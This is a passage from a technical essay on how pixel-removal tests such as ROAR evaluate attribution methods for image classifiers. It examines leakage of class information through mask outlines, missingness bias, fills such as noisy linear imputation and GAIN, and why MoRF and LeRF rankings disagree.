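If the network relies on the outline, it will often label the second version "truck", so its accuracy will be much lower than on the first. If it relies on the surviving pixels, the two accuracies should be similar. The truck's mask probably covers less of the dog than another dog's mask would, so the surviving pixels should, if anything, make the second version easier to classify. A large drop in accuracy would therefore be strong evidence that the network relies on the outline.

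Another control is to shuffle the masks among the images before retraining. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) prove that masks drawn independently of the class contain no class information, because if $M$ is independent of $C$, then $H(M\mid C)=H(M)$ and $I(C;M)=0$. Shuffling keeps the same collection of shapes and breaks their link to the class. But it also changes which pixels survive, so a change in accuracy could come from either the broken link or the different pixels, which makes this control harder to interpret than the test with conflicting masks.

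The size of the leak may differ on other data. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and a rough outline may be enough to tell a truck from a horse. An outline may help much less in telling apart the 101 dishes in Food-101, many of which are served on round plates. Rong and colleagues used Food-101 to compare rankings of attribution methods, but they ran the mask-only classifier on CIFAR-10 alone. A different architecture could also produce attribution maps with more or less informative outlines.

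### How untouched networks react to removed patches

Rong and colleagues' original network was 44.1% accurate when the constant colour replaced the tenth of pixels that IG-SG ranked highest, and 14.7% accurate when it replaced the top half. The outlines that a specially trained network could use gave the original network little or no help. But removal shapes can still affect a network that hasn't been retrained if they resemble something it learned to recognise.

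Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As more patches disappeared, the predictions of a ResNet-50 shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the missing regions rather than by what remains.

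Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern when they filled the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, so the colour black is not the main cause. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still shows some of what it is supposed to hide.

The bias can reverse the result of a removal test. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) removed patches from ImageNet photographs, either in random order or most salient first, and plotted a ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of patches removed. A network that was never wrong would have an area of 1 under this curve. Removing the most salient patches first should lower accuracy faster and so give a smaller area than removing them in random order.

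| Fill for 16 × 16 patches | Random order | Most salient first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey (the ImageNet mean) | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Removing random patches did more damage than removing salient ones when the fill was black or grey. An evaluator using either fill would have concluded that a random ranking finds the important patches better than a saliency map does. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that this happens because randomly removed patches leave scattered squares that resemble a maze or a crossword, while salient patches usually lie next to each other.

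Layer masking, their own method, restores the expected order. It passes the mask through the network along with the image. At each layer, it discards whatever depends only on removed pixels and extends the visible region slightly past its edge with averages of neighbouring values, so that the edge does not activate the network's edge detectors. The expected order also appeared with black and grey fill when they removed irregular segments instead of squares. With one segmentation, black fill gave 0.395 for random removal and 0.124 for removing the most salient segments first. So the reversal depends on the shape of the removed pieces as well as on the fill.

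Jain and colleagues found a related failure with LIME, an attribution method that switches off random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Removing random patches changed the prediction about as often, so the test did not distinguish LIME's explanation from a random one. The test did distinguish them after they trained the ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out.

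### Masks shaped like the missing object

An object-shaped hole might help the network, as in ROAR, whereas a crossword pattern misleads it. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They covered the relevant object with a mask that exactly followed its outline. For comparison, they cut the same mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the shape.

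The broken mask leaves parts of the object visible, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions does not measure the effect of shape alone. The visible parts are the same for every fill, so Balasubramanian and Feizi compared this difference across fills. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with broken ones. This is what one would expect if black and grey object-shaped holes help the network identify what is missing, and black and grey fragments mislead its predictions.

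The effect varied by class. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking. These objects have distinctive shapes and are close in colour to the fills, and a black patch in the shape of sunglasses looks very much like sunglasses. The experiment cannot separate the effects of shape and colour. Black fill also made some birds look like other species, so the network often labelled a prairie grouse a black grouse, and a bee-eater a kite or a vulture. A visible fill can therefore make a network that has not been retrained seem to depend on the removed pixels less or more than it does.

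Training on partly erased images solves only part of the problem, because a network can still recognize an object by the outline of the erased patch. A ResNet-50 trained with grey erasures was at least about as accurate with grey or black fill as with layer masking. But for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths, its accuracy still fell less when the object-shaped hole was filled with black or grey than when layer masking was used.

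More recent work confirms that an outline can influence a classifier on its own. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment that adjusts the outline of a plain grey-scale shape to make a classifier as confident as possible in a chosen class. Because these shapes are optimized for that effect, a removal mask of the same class may influence the classifier much less.

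### Vision transformers and missingness bias

Vision transformers are less vulnerable than convolutional networks. They cut an image into patches and convert each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of removed patches without filling anything in. A small transformer, ViT-S, then mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. It was less stable when they blacked out the patches instead, but still far more stable than a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the ResNet-50 again changed its predictions sooner than the transformer with dropped tokens.

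Hesse and colleagues deleted the patches whose removal lowered ImageNet accuracy most, before and after fine-tuning a ResNet-50 and a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, on images with randomly deleted patches. After fine-tuning, the drop in accuracy shrank from 34 to 23 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and from 24 to 18 for the transformer. The reduction, which was smaller but not negligible for the transformer, gives a rough idea of how much of the original drop came from unfamiliarity with deleted patches.

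Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that blacking out patches of brain scans shifted a ViT-B/16's predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. This bias persisted when they avoided masking the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. Adding a single linear layer to the output of the unchanged network corrected much of the bias, which suggests that masking disturbed the network's internal processing less than its predictions. They note that it is unknown how the bias depends on the variety of the data and on the architecture.

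Their measure of missingness bias compares how often the network predicts each class $c$ with patches removed, $q(c)$, and on whole images, $p(c)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q(c)\log_2\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

If a network calls 50% of the whole scans healthy, and 80% of them healthy once patches are missing, the bias is about 0.28 bits. The measure is zero whenever the overall frequencies stay the same. They would stay the same even if an outline led the network to the correct class in every image, so this measure cannot detect the leak that the mask-only classifier found.

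## Filling removed pixels so that the mask cannot be seen

The attribution method under test determines the outline of the mask, so an evaluator cannot change the outline without changing what is being evaluated. The evaluator can freely choose how to fill the removed pixels, and Rong and colleagues use the fill to hide the outline.

### The condition for a hidden mask

Ideally, a person who saw the filled-in image $x'$ would learn nothing from it about the mask $M$. Rong and colleagues call a fill minimally revealing if

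$$I(x';M\mid C)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(x';M)\approx 0$$

The first part means that, among images of the same class $C$, the filled-in image gives no information about the mask. The second means that it gives almost none when the class is unknown.

To see why this stops the leak, take the information that the class and the image together give about the mask, and split it in both possible orders:

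$$I(M;C)+I(M;x'\mid C)=I(M;C,x')=I(M;x')+I(M;C\mid x')$$

Moving two terms across gives

$$\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{Mask Information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{Mitigator}}=I(x';M)-I(x';M\mid C)$$

The left side is the Evaluation Outcome minus the Feature Information. Under the condition, the right side is close to zero, so the Mitigator nearly cancels the Mask Information.

The second part of the condition is enough to prevent inflated scores, because $I(x';M\mid C)$ cannot be negative and so the excess is never larger than $I(x';M)$. The first part prevents the opposite error, which appeared in the disc images when a one-sided mask covered the disc 90% of the time and the fill was grey. In those images, a visible disc proves that the mask is on the other side, even though the grey fill is invisible, and no constant colour can prevent this. $I(x';M)$ is therefore 0.10 bits and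 $I(x';M\mid C)$ is 0.47, so the Evaluation Outcome is 0.37 bits lower than the Feature Information.

For $I(x';M)$ to count as "approximately zero", it has to be small compared with the 3.3 bits of information in a CIFAR-10 class label. Hiding most of the mask is not enough, because a mask that marks half of an image's 1,024 pixels can hold up to about 1,019 bits. If a fill hid 99.8% of that information, about 2 bits could still leak, and in the worst case all of it would be about the class.

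### Whether image and mask can be independent

Rong and colleagues would prefer $I(x';M)$ to be exactly zero, but they write that this is impossible in general because an image and a mask that both depend on the class must share some information about it.

With two classes this is correct, provided the first part of the condition holds. Let class 1 have probability $p$. Take any property $A$ of the image, which occurs with probability $a_1$ in class 1 and $a_0$ in class 0, and any property $B$ of the mask, with probabilities $b_1$ and $b_0$. If image and mask are independent within each class, then

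$$P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)P(B)=p(1-p)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0)$$

When the image and the mask both depend on the class, they cannot be independent overall, because some pair of properties makes both differences nonzero. For example, if the image and the mask each indicate the correct one of two equally likely classes 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of images and share 0.32 bits of information.

The claim fails with four classes. Suppose a disc image has a light or dark background and a disc on the left or right, and each of the four combinations is a separate class. The mask always covers the disc and the fill matches the background, so the filled-in image shows only the shade and the mask shows only the side. The filled-in image and the mask are independent, so $I(x';M)=0$ exactly, and each gives one of the two bits needed to identify the class. The Mask Information and the Mitigator are both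 1 bit, so they cancel.

If image and mask are independent within each class, the minimum they must share follows from the equations above:

$$I(x';M)\ge I(C;x')+I(C;M)-H(C)$$

For the four disc classes, this is $1+1-2=0$. On CIFAR-10, the IG-SG masks at their most informative contained at least about 1.9 of the 3.3 bits about the class, so some overlap is unavoidable once the filled-in images contain more than about 1.4 bits.

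Such overlap can occur even when the fill leaves no trace of the mask. The water around a ship and a ship-shaped mask both indicate the class "ship", and a network could predict that class from the water alone. This overlap still counts as leakage under the definition, so the fill can fail the condition.

### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues wanted a fill that came close to the condition, ran quickly on every image in a dataset and had few settings, preferably none, because each setting is another choice that might influence the result. They started from the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between two pixels that share a side is 0.89, and between diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. Noisy linear imputation therefore estimates a removed pixel from the eight pixels around it:

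$$x=\frac{S}{6}+\frac{T}{12}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the four direct neighbours, which share a side with the pixel, and $T$ is the sum of the four diagonal ones.

Each neighbour's weight depends on how many steps away it is on the pixel grid. A direct neighbour is one step away and a diagonal neighbour is two, so the diagonal gets half the weight. The eight weights must sum to 1, so the direct weight $w$ satisfies $4w+4(w/2)=1$, which gives $w=\tfrac16$. The weights need no tuning, but they are not guaranteed to give the best possible estimate. Because they sum to 1, a gap in an area of uniform colour gets exactly that colour.

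The procedure for one image is:

1. Treat the value of each removed pixel as an unknown.
2. Write the equation above for each unknown, and insert the actual values of any neighbours that survived.
3. Solve all the equations together, separately for each colour channel.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each solution. Leave the surviving pixels as they are.

Suppose a single pixel is missing, its four direct neighbours sum to 2.0 and its four diagonal neighbours also sum to 2.0. Its value before the noise is

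$$\frac{2.0}{6}+\frac{2.0}{12}\approx 0.333+0.167=0.5$$

If two pixels next to each other are missing, each appears in the other's equation. Let the seven surviving neighbours of the first contribute 0.40 and those of the second 0.45:

$$a=0.40+\frac b6,\qquad b=0.45+\frac a6$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $a=0.475+a/36$, so $a\approx 0.489$ and $b\approx 0.531$. If each pixel were filled from its surviving neighbours alone, the values would be 0.48 and 0.54, so solving the equations jointly brings them slightly closer together.

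Removing half of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 512 unknowns, but each equation contains at most nine of them. Nearly all the system's coefficients are therefore zero, and standard software solves such sparse systems quickly.

Pixels at the border have fewer than eight neighbours. In the code by Leemann (2022), the fill drops the missing neighbours and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. A corner pixel has two direct neighbours and one diagonal neighbour. Their weights sum to $\tfrac5{12}$ and become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling.

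### What the noise is for

Without noise, a network could find the filled pixels with one small filter that subtracts the weighted mean of the eight neighbours from each pixel. The result would be exactly zero at every filled pixel and rarely zero elsewhere. Rong and colleagues add noise to keep a network from learning this relation.

How well this works depends on the photograph. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels barely differ, so the added noise may show up as speckle. In grass, neighbouring pixels differ by much more than the noise adds, so the filled ones may look too smooth. The code also draws the noise independently for each colour channel, whereas fine natural detail often makes all three channels lighter or darker together. A network might also use that difference to detect the filled pixels.

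The amount of noise also varies between implementations. A version of Leemann's code for pytorch-grad-cam, a library of attribution methods, defaults to 0.01, a tenth of the value in the paper. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is roughly 3 of the usual 255 brightness levels instead of 26. Two evaluators can therefore both report using noisy linear imputation even though one's fills are easier to detect than the other's.

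### Large holes

Inside a large hole, a removed pixel has no surviving neighbours at all. The equations still have a solution, because information spreads inwards from the edge of the hole, but the solution is smooth. A vertical gap five columns wide shows how. Let the surviving column on its left have a brightness of 0.2 throughout and the one on its right 0.8. All pixels in a column then get the same value, and the weights of the left neighbours, the right neighbours and the neighbours in the same column each add up to $\tfrac13$. If $v_n$ is the value in column $n$,

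$$v_n=\frac{v_{n-1}+v_n+v_{n+1}}3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_n=\frac{v_{n-1}+v_{n+1}}2$$

The five columns become 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, whether the gap used to contain a face or a brick wall.

Fine detail at the edge does not continue into the hole either. If the pixels next to the gap alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 from row to row, the stripes cancel in the first filled column, except near the top and bottom of the image. Each pixel in that column gets $\tfrac16$ of the contrast from the known pixel directly beside it and $-\tfrac1{12}$ from each of the two known pixels diagonal to it, and these sum to zero.

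Each filled pixel is an average of its surroundings, so before noise is added, no pixel inside a hole can be brighter than the brightest pixel at its edge or darker than the darkest. A large hole therefore becomes a blurred patch covered in even noise. This patch is far less conspicuous than a grey silhouette, but a network can learn to detect areas without natural texture. A single missing pixel is much harder to detect, so the fill hides scattered masks better than compact ones.

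### How well the fill hides the mask

To test how well noisy linear imputation hides the mask, Rong and colleagues trained the same three-layer imputation predictor that had found constant-colour pixels almost without error. They removed pixels at random, so if a fill left no trace, the predictor could do no better than guess the more common label, filled or original, for every pixel. It would mislabel 30% of the pixels when 30% are removed and 50% when half are removed. The predictor's error rate was much closer to these rates with noisy linear imputation than with a constant colour.

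This supports the claim that the fill hides masks better. But the random masks suited the fill. When half the pixels are removed at random, more than 99 in 100 removed pixels have at least one surviving neighbour. In a solid hole of ten by ten pixels, only 36 of the 100 do. So although using random masks is harmless when the fill is a constant colour, it probably matters a lot here, especially for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects.

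If the predictor, a small network, recovers the mask, the information is clearly there, but its failure doesn't prove that the mask is hidden. A larger network may still succeed, and the ResNet-18 that ROAR retrains is much larger. A network can also see an outline without judging each pixel well. If it misjudges 30% of the pixels, independently of one another, a majority vote over a block of nine pixels that are all removed or all original would still be right 90% of the time, which might be enough to make out a large shape.

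### Filling with a generative network

Rong and colleagues also tested a more elaborate fill, Generative Adversarial Imputation Nets (GAIN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator fills in missing pixels, and the discriminator learns to detect which pixels the generator filled. The discriminator's task is much the same as the imputation predictor's, so GAIN trains directly for the quality that the predictor measures. GAIN came closest to the ideal error rate.

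Rong and colleagues trained GAIN on CIFAR-10 with sixteen combinations of two of its settings, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) each. One setting, $\alpha$, controls how strongly the generator must reproduce the pixels that are not missing. The other, the hint rate, controls how much help the discriminator gets. The mean squared difference from the original pixels varied almost sixfold, from 0.0085 to 0.0484. The best combination had the largest $\alpha$ and the smallest hint rate they tried, so values outside that range might have done better. For Food-101, they used a hint rate ten times as large.

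GAIN's filled-in images look more natural than those from the linear method, but they contain details that were not in the photograph. With 30% of the pixels removed from a picture of a dog, GAIN changed the dog's colour, added patterns to its body and made the background noisy. With 90% removed, it produced artefacts that Rong and colleagues thought might distort the evaluation again. The linear fill grows blurrier as more pixels are removed but does not add such patterns.

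GAIN also takes longer. A full evaluation of Integrated Gradients with retraining took 3,903 seconds with a constant colour, 4,686 with the linear fill and 6,421 with GAIN. Rong and colleagues recommend the linear fill because of GAIN's running time, tuning and artefacts, even though GAIN hides the mask better.

### When the fill restores the evidence

If hiding the mask were all that mattered, accuracy under MoRF (most relevant first) should be lowest with GAIN. These are the accuracies of the networks that Rong and colleagues retrained after IG-SG had chosen the pixels to remove:

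| Fill | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 74.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear | 69.7% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 60.4% |
| GAIN | 74.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 59.4% |

The linear fill lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with the constant colour, as expected if the network could no longer fully use the outlines. With GAIN, accuracy was higher than with the linear fill at every share of pixels removed except 90%, and at 10% it was nearly the same as with the constant colour. The pattern was the same for GB-SG, with 76.6% for GAIN and 72.8% for the linear fill at 10%.

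One interpretation is that GAIN restores some of the evidence that the test is meant to remove. If the test removes a dog's eye and leaves the muzzle, a good generator will probably paint an eye. Rong and colleagues encouraged this by choosing the tuning settings that best reproduced the original pixels.

The generator fills in the missing eye using only the surviving pixels and the mask, so by the data processing inequality the filled-in image cannot contain more information about the class than those two contain together. But GAIN was trained on complete photographs, whereas the retrained network is trained only on damaged ones, so GAIN may make faint evidence in the surviving pixels easier for the network to recognize.

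The original network's accuracy fits this reading. With half the pixels removed in the same order, it correctly classified 66.6% of the images filled by GAIN and 45.6% of those with the linear fill. It had never trained on masks, so it could not have learned what their outlines mean. However, GAIN's images look more like its training images, which could explain part of the difference.

The results for LeRF (least relevant first) are mixed. When half the pixels were removed using GB-SG's ranking, retrained networks reached 72.2% accuracy with GAIN and 69.8% with the linear fill. With IG-SG, the linear fill did better, at 81.3% compared with 78.2% for GAIN. GAIN's invented patterns may lower accuracy when the surviving pixels already show the class clearly, or the linear fill may still reveal outlines that GAIN hides.

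GAIN could also leak the class through the colours and textures it generates. Its generator receives the mask as an input, so a horse-shaped outline could influence what fills it. The predictor detects traces of the filled pixels' positions and might miss this leak entirely. Restoration is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the higher accuracies. Testing it would require a comparison in which the generator fills the same gaps without access to the outline's overall shape, for instance by working on small pieces of the image.

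If the interpretation is right, hiding a mask conflicts with destroying evidence, because the least conspicuous fill is whatever was probably there before. The linear fill has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a single removed pixel gets a value close to its old one whenever its neighbours resemble it. The linear fill cannot restore the contents of a solid hole, which gives an advantage to attribution methods that mark compact areas.

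The linear fill also works only where neighbouring values are similar. In a table of patient data, the age column may be next to the blood pressure column, and averaging the two would be meaningless. The Quantus documentation therefore advises users to apply ROAD only to images.

### Subtracting the attribution map instead of removing pixels

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* treats the attribution map $v$ as a direction and subtracts it from the image, a little more at each step, so it needs no mask. Masking removes each pixel entirely or not at all, so it ignores how large the scores are. If two pixels carry all the class information, an attribution that scores them 1 and 2 gets the same result as one that scores them 2 and 1, because accuracy falls only after both are gone.

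The difference $x-v$ creates a new leak because the attribution map leaves a faint pattern in the image, and a retrained network can learn which patterns go with which class. GOAR therefore adds random noise $w$ and passes $x-v+w$ through a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones. The noise amounts to 16% of the model's full range, or about four of its 25 denoising steps. The model treats the attribution pattern as part of the noise and should remove both. GOAR then trains a new network on the cleaned images.

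Without the diffusion step, every attribution method scored worse than a random map. The retrained networks' gradients showed grid-like patterns that the original network's gradients lacked, which suggests that the retrained networks had learned to use traces of the subtraction. So a test can leak the class even without a mask if it visibly alters each image according to its attribution map.

With the diffusion step, GOAR separated attribution methods that ROAR and debiased retraining scored almost alike. One demonstration uses artificial data with 64 features and two classes, whose means are 1 and $-1$ in every feature. GOAR gave better scores to attributions that were closer to the true direction between the classes, while the two pixel-removal tests gave them all the same score. This is weaker evidence against pixel removal than it seems, because all 64 features are equally informative,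 so a test based on rankings should score every ranking the same. The paper accepts pixel removal when the aim is to rank individual pixels.

The diffusion model shares some of GAIN's problems. It may redraw features that the subtraction weakened, and the experiment without the diffusion step does not measure how often this happens. It may also fail to remove broad, gradual patterns, so a smooth attribution map could still leave a readable trace. Cleaning all of CIFAR-10 takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, and the cleaning must be repeated for each strength of subtraction.

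### The baseline-mismatch objection

Cai and colleagues object to both repairs. They argue that most attribution methods define importance relative to a baseline that represents the absence of a feature. A test that fills pixels with something other than that baseline uses a different definition of absence, which can bias the result.

Integrated Gradients (IG) can score a pixel correctly relative to its baseline but be tested with a different fill. Suppose a dog's dark eye contains a pixel with brightness 0.1, surrounded by fur at 0.6, and the class score for "dog" falls by 2 for each unit of brightness. With a black baseline, IG gives the pixel a score of $-2\times(0.1-0)=-0.2$, because painting it black would raise the class score slightly. A linear fill would set the pixel to about 0.6 and lower the class score by $2\times(0.6-0.1)=1.0$. In a test with the linear fill, the pixel therefore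 counts strongly in favour of the class, although IG correctly scored it as counting slightly against the class compared with black.

The objection is sound only for attribution methods that use a baseline, which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient do not. The mismatch also existed before the repairs, since anyone who combines a black baseline for IG with mean-colour fill in ROAR already defines a missing pixel in two ways. Cai and colleagues argue the point in general terms, and their main experiments do not measure the size of the bias.

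An evaluator cannot easily give integrated gradients (IG) a linear fill as its baseline, because the fill for a pixel depends on which of its neighbours are also missing. The fill therefore changes with the share of pixels removed, and the evaluator does not know which pixels will be removed until IG has produced its scores.

Cai and colleagues also argue that a generative fill makes it impossible to control precisely how the test changes an image. They are criticizing GOAR, but the new markings that GAIN gave the dog are a clear example of the problem. When accuracy changes after such a fill, the cause may be the loss of the original pixels or the addition of the painted ones.

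In their own small-scale experiments, Cai and colleagues filled removed pixels with the same baseline that IG used. IG then consistently beat the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when the test kept the highest-ranked pixels, which they attribute to its explicit use of a baseline. IG may have done better partly because it and the test represented missing pixels in the same way, while the other two methods had no way of representing them. A constant baseline also makes the mask visible again, and a leak through the mask's outline raises the score when a test keeps the highest-ranked pixels.

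## Why the two removal orders rank methods differently

A leak through the mask's outline makes a method look worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) and better when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). The two orders then disagree about which methods are better, although both test the same pixel ranking and would otherwise be expected to favour roughly the same methods. Rong and colleagues therefore treated better agreement between the orders as evidence for their way of filling in removed pixels.

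### Measuring agreement on four methods

Spearman's coefficient measures how similarly two tests order the same $n$ methods. Each test gives the best method rank 1 and the worst rank $n$, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give $-1$, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. These are the ranks of the four Integrated Gradients (IG) variants on CIFAR-10, with retraining and a constant fill:

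| Method | MoRF rank | LeRF rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| IG-Var | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| IG-SQ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IG-SG | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squared rank differences sum to 14, so $\rho = 1-84/60=-0.4$. With the noisy linear fill, both removal orders rank the methods IG-SG, IG, IG-SQ, IG-Var, so $\rho = 1$.

Most of the disagreement comes from IG-SG, whose masks alone were enough for almost 80% accuracy. This is consistent with a leak, though one that seems to act mainly under MoRF. With half the pixels removed, switching from the constant to the linear fill lowered IG-SG's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points under MoRF but left it unchanged at 81.3% under LeRF. IG-SG probably ranked lower under MoRF than under LeRF because of the outlines in its masks, but its high accuracy under LeRF did not depend on them.

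A leak could in principle reverse the ranking completely. At 50% removal, both orders divide the image with the same mask but fill opposite halves. A network that used only the mask's outline would be equally accurate under both orders, so the best method under one order would be the worst under the other.

### Agreement over all eight methods

Rong and colleagues then ranked all eight methods at each share of pixels removed and computed the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF ranks:

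| Dataset and network | Constant fill | Linear fill | GAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

From the improvement on CIFAR-10, they suggest that leakage might be responsible for "a major share of the inconsistency".

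The reported error margins for these figures are at most 0.04, but they reflect only the variation across five reruns with the same methods and data. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt7$, or about 0.38. Combining seven removal shares reduces this spread, though probably not by much, because a method that does well at 30% removal tends to do well at 40%. The eight methods also fall into two families of four, and within each family SQ and Var are nearly duplicates. The rise from −0.01 to 0.61 is still large, but a value such as 0.32 is hard to distinguish from chance.

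### How much of the disagreement comes from the leak

On CIFAR-10, the linear fill raised agreement between the two removal orders from 0.01 to 0.58 for the original network, almost as much as for the retrained networks. The original network had never trained on masks, so it could not have learned which outlines go with which class. The fill probably helped it by making the damaged images look more like photographs. A fill can therefore make the two orders agree more without stopping a leak.

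Unfamiliar images are a poor explanation for the retrained networks, which had trained on the same fill. For them, it helps to change the fill in one order at a time. Rong and colleagues report the correlations for these mixed pairs in an appendix but do not discuss them:

| MoRF fill | LeRF fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | Food-101, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | −0.01 | −0.26 |
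| Constant | Linear | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| Linear | Constant | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| GAIN | GAIN | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Linear | GAIN | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement in agreement comes from changing the MoRF fill. On Food-101, changing only that fill gives more agreement than changing both. So the constant fill mainly distorts the MoRF ranking. A class leak through the mask would have this effect, because accuracy under LeRF is often already near its ceiling and the mask's outline can add little to it.

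If the leak were the main problem, GAIN should restore more agreement than the linear fill, because it hides masks better. On CIFAR-10, it restores about half as much. In the mixed pairs, however, GAIN does almost as well as the linear fill when it is used only under LeRF, so its weakness is in the MoRF ranking. Under MoRF, a generator could repaint the evidence that the test removed. If GAIN does this, the low value of 0.32 reflects that side effect and is weak evidence against a leak.

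On Food-101 without retraining, the two removal orders agreed less when the masks were better hidden. Rong and colleagues reply that the accuracy curves on this dataset are often so close together that small differences change the ranking. This could explain the linear fill's correlation of −0.03, but it explains GAIN's −0.44 less convincingly, because random errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero. Reruns gave the same values to two decimal places, so any instability would have to come from something the reruns did not vary, such as the network or the choice of test images. The result counts against the claim that the linear fill makes evaluations consistent in general. It is less relevant to the leak, which requires a network that has learned to use mask outlines.

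They also argue that full agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, because the orders can test different abilities. Suppose one method finds the few decisive pixels but ranks the rest at random, while another separates the object from the background but ranks the object's pixels badly. The first method should do better when MoRF removes a few pixels, and the second should do better when LeRF removes the background.

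This is reasonable, but it weakens agreement as a measure of quality. If the correct level of agreement is not 1, nobody knows whether 0.61 is closer to it than 0.32. Agreement can also be meaningless, since two tests that ranked methods alphabetically would agree perfectly.

### The Sign issue

Cai and colleagues blame the difference on the strongly negative pixels that ROAR leaves in place, a distortion they call the Sign issue. At 90% removal, ROAR keeps only the tenth of pixels with the lowest scores. Irrelevant pixels score near zero, so this tenth contains the strongest evidence against the explained class.

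Their handwritten digits show how this can happen. The pixels with negative scores form a 1 in one image of a 7, and a 4 in one image of a 9. If removal erases the strokes of the real 1s, a retrained network can learn to classify a shape like a 1 as a 7.

A negative score does not even require the feature to count against the class directly. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose an image could show a truck, a car or a horse, and all three have a raw score of 0. Visible wheels add 1 to "truck", 3 to "car" and nothing to "horse". The probability of "truck" changes from

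$$\frac{1}{1+1+1}\approx 33\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^3+e^0}\approx 11\%$$

The wheels get a positive attribution if the method explains the raw score for "truck" and a negative one if it explains the probability. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. An evaluator can therefore change which pixels ROAR removes by choosing a different output to explain.

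Their theorem, that a shared feature becomes more informative about one class when removal deletes it from the other, does not always hold, because its proof uses a first-order approximation that can fail. For example, in a dataset with three equally common classes, wheels might appear in every car image, one in ten truck images and no horse images. Before removal, wheels give 0.13 bits of information about whether an image shows a truck, mostly because they suggest that it does not. After removal deletes them from every car image, they give only 0.05 bits. A feature is certain to become more informative if it is more common in the class than it is, on average, outside it.

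### Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad applied to the gradient, and IG on three datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs). They used a different type of convolutional network for each dataset and averaged five training runs. With 90% of the pixels removed, retrained networks reached these accuracies, in per cent:

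| Dataset | Pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Highest-ranked 10% | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-ranked 10% | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
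| STL-10 | Highest-ranked 10% | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random removal, though for IG on STL-10 the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The three methods also ranked differently under the two removal orders, with a Spearman coefficient between the rankings of −1 on MNIST, −0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on STL-10.

They recommend keep-and-retrain, which is LeRF with a new network. It tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are useful, without requiring the remaining pixels to be useless. A network may ignore some informative pixels because others contain the same information. Unlike keep-and-retrain, ROAR penalizes an attribution method for leaving such pixels in place, even when the method describes the network correctly.

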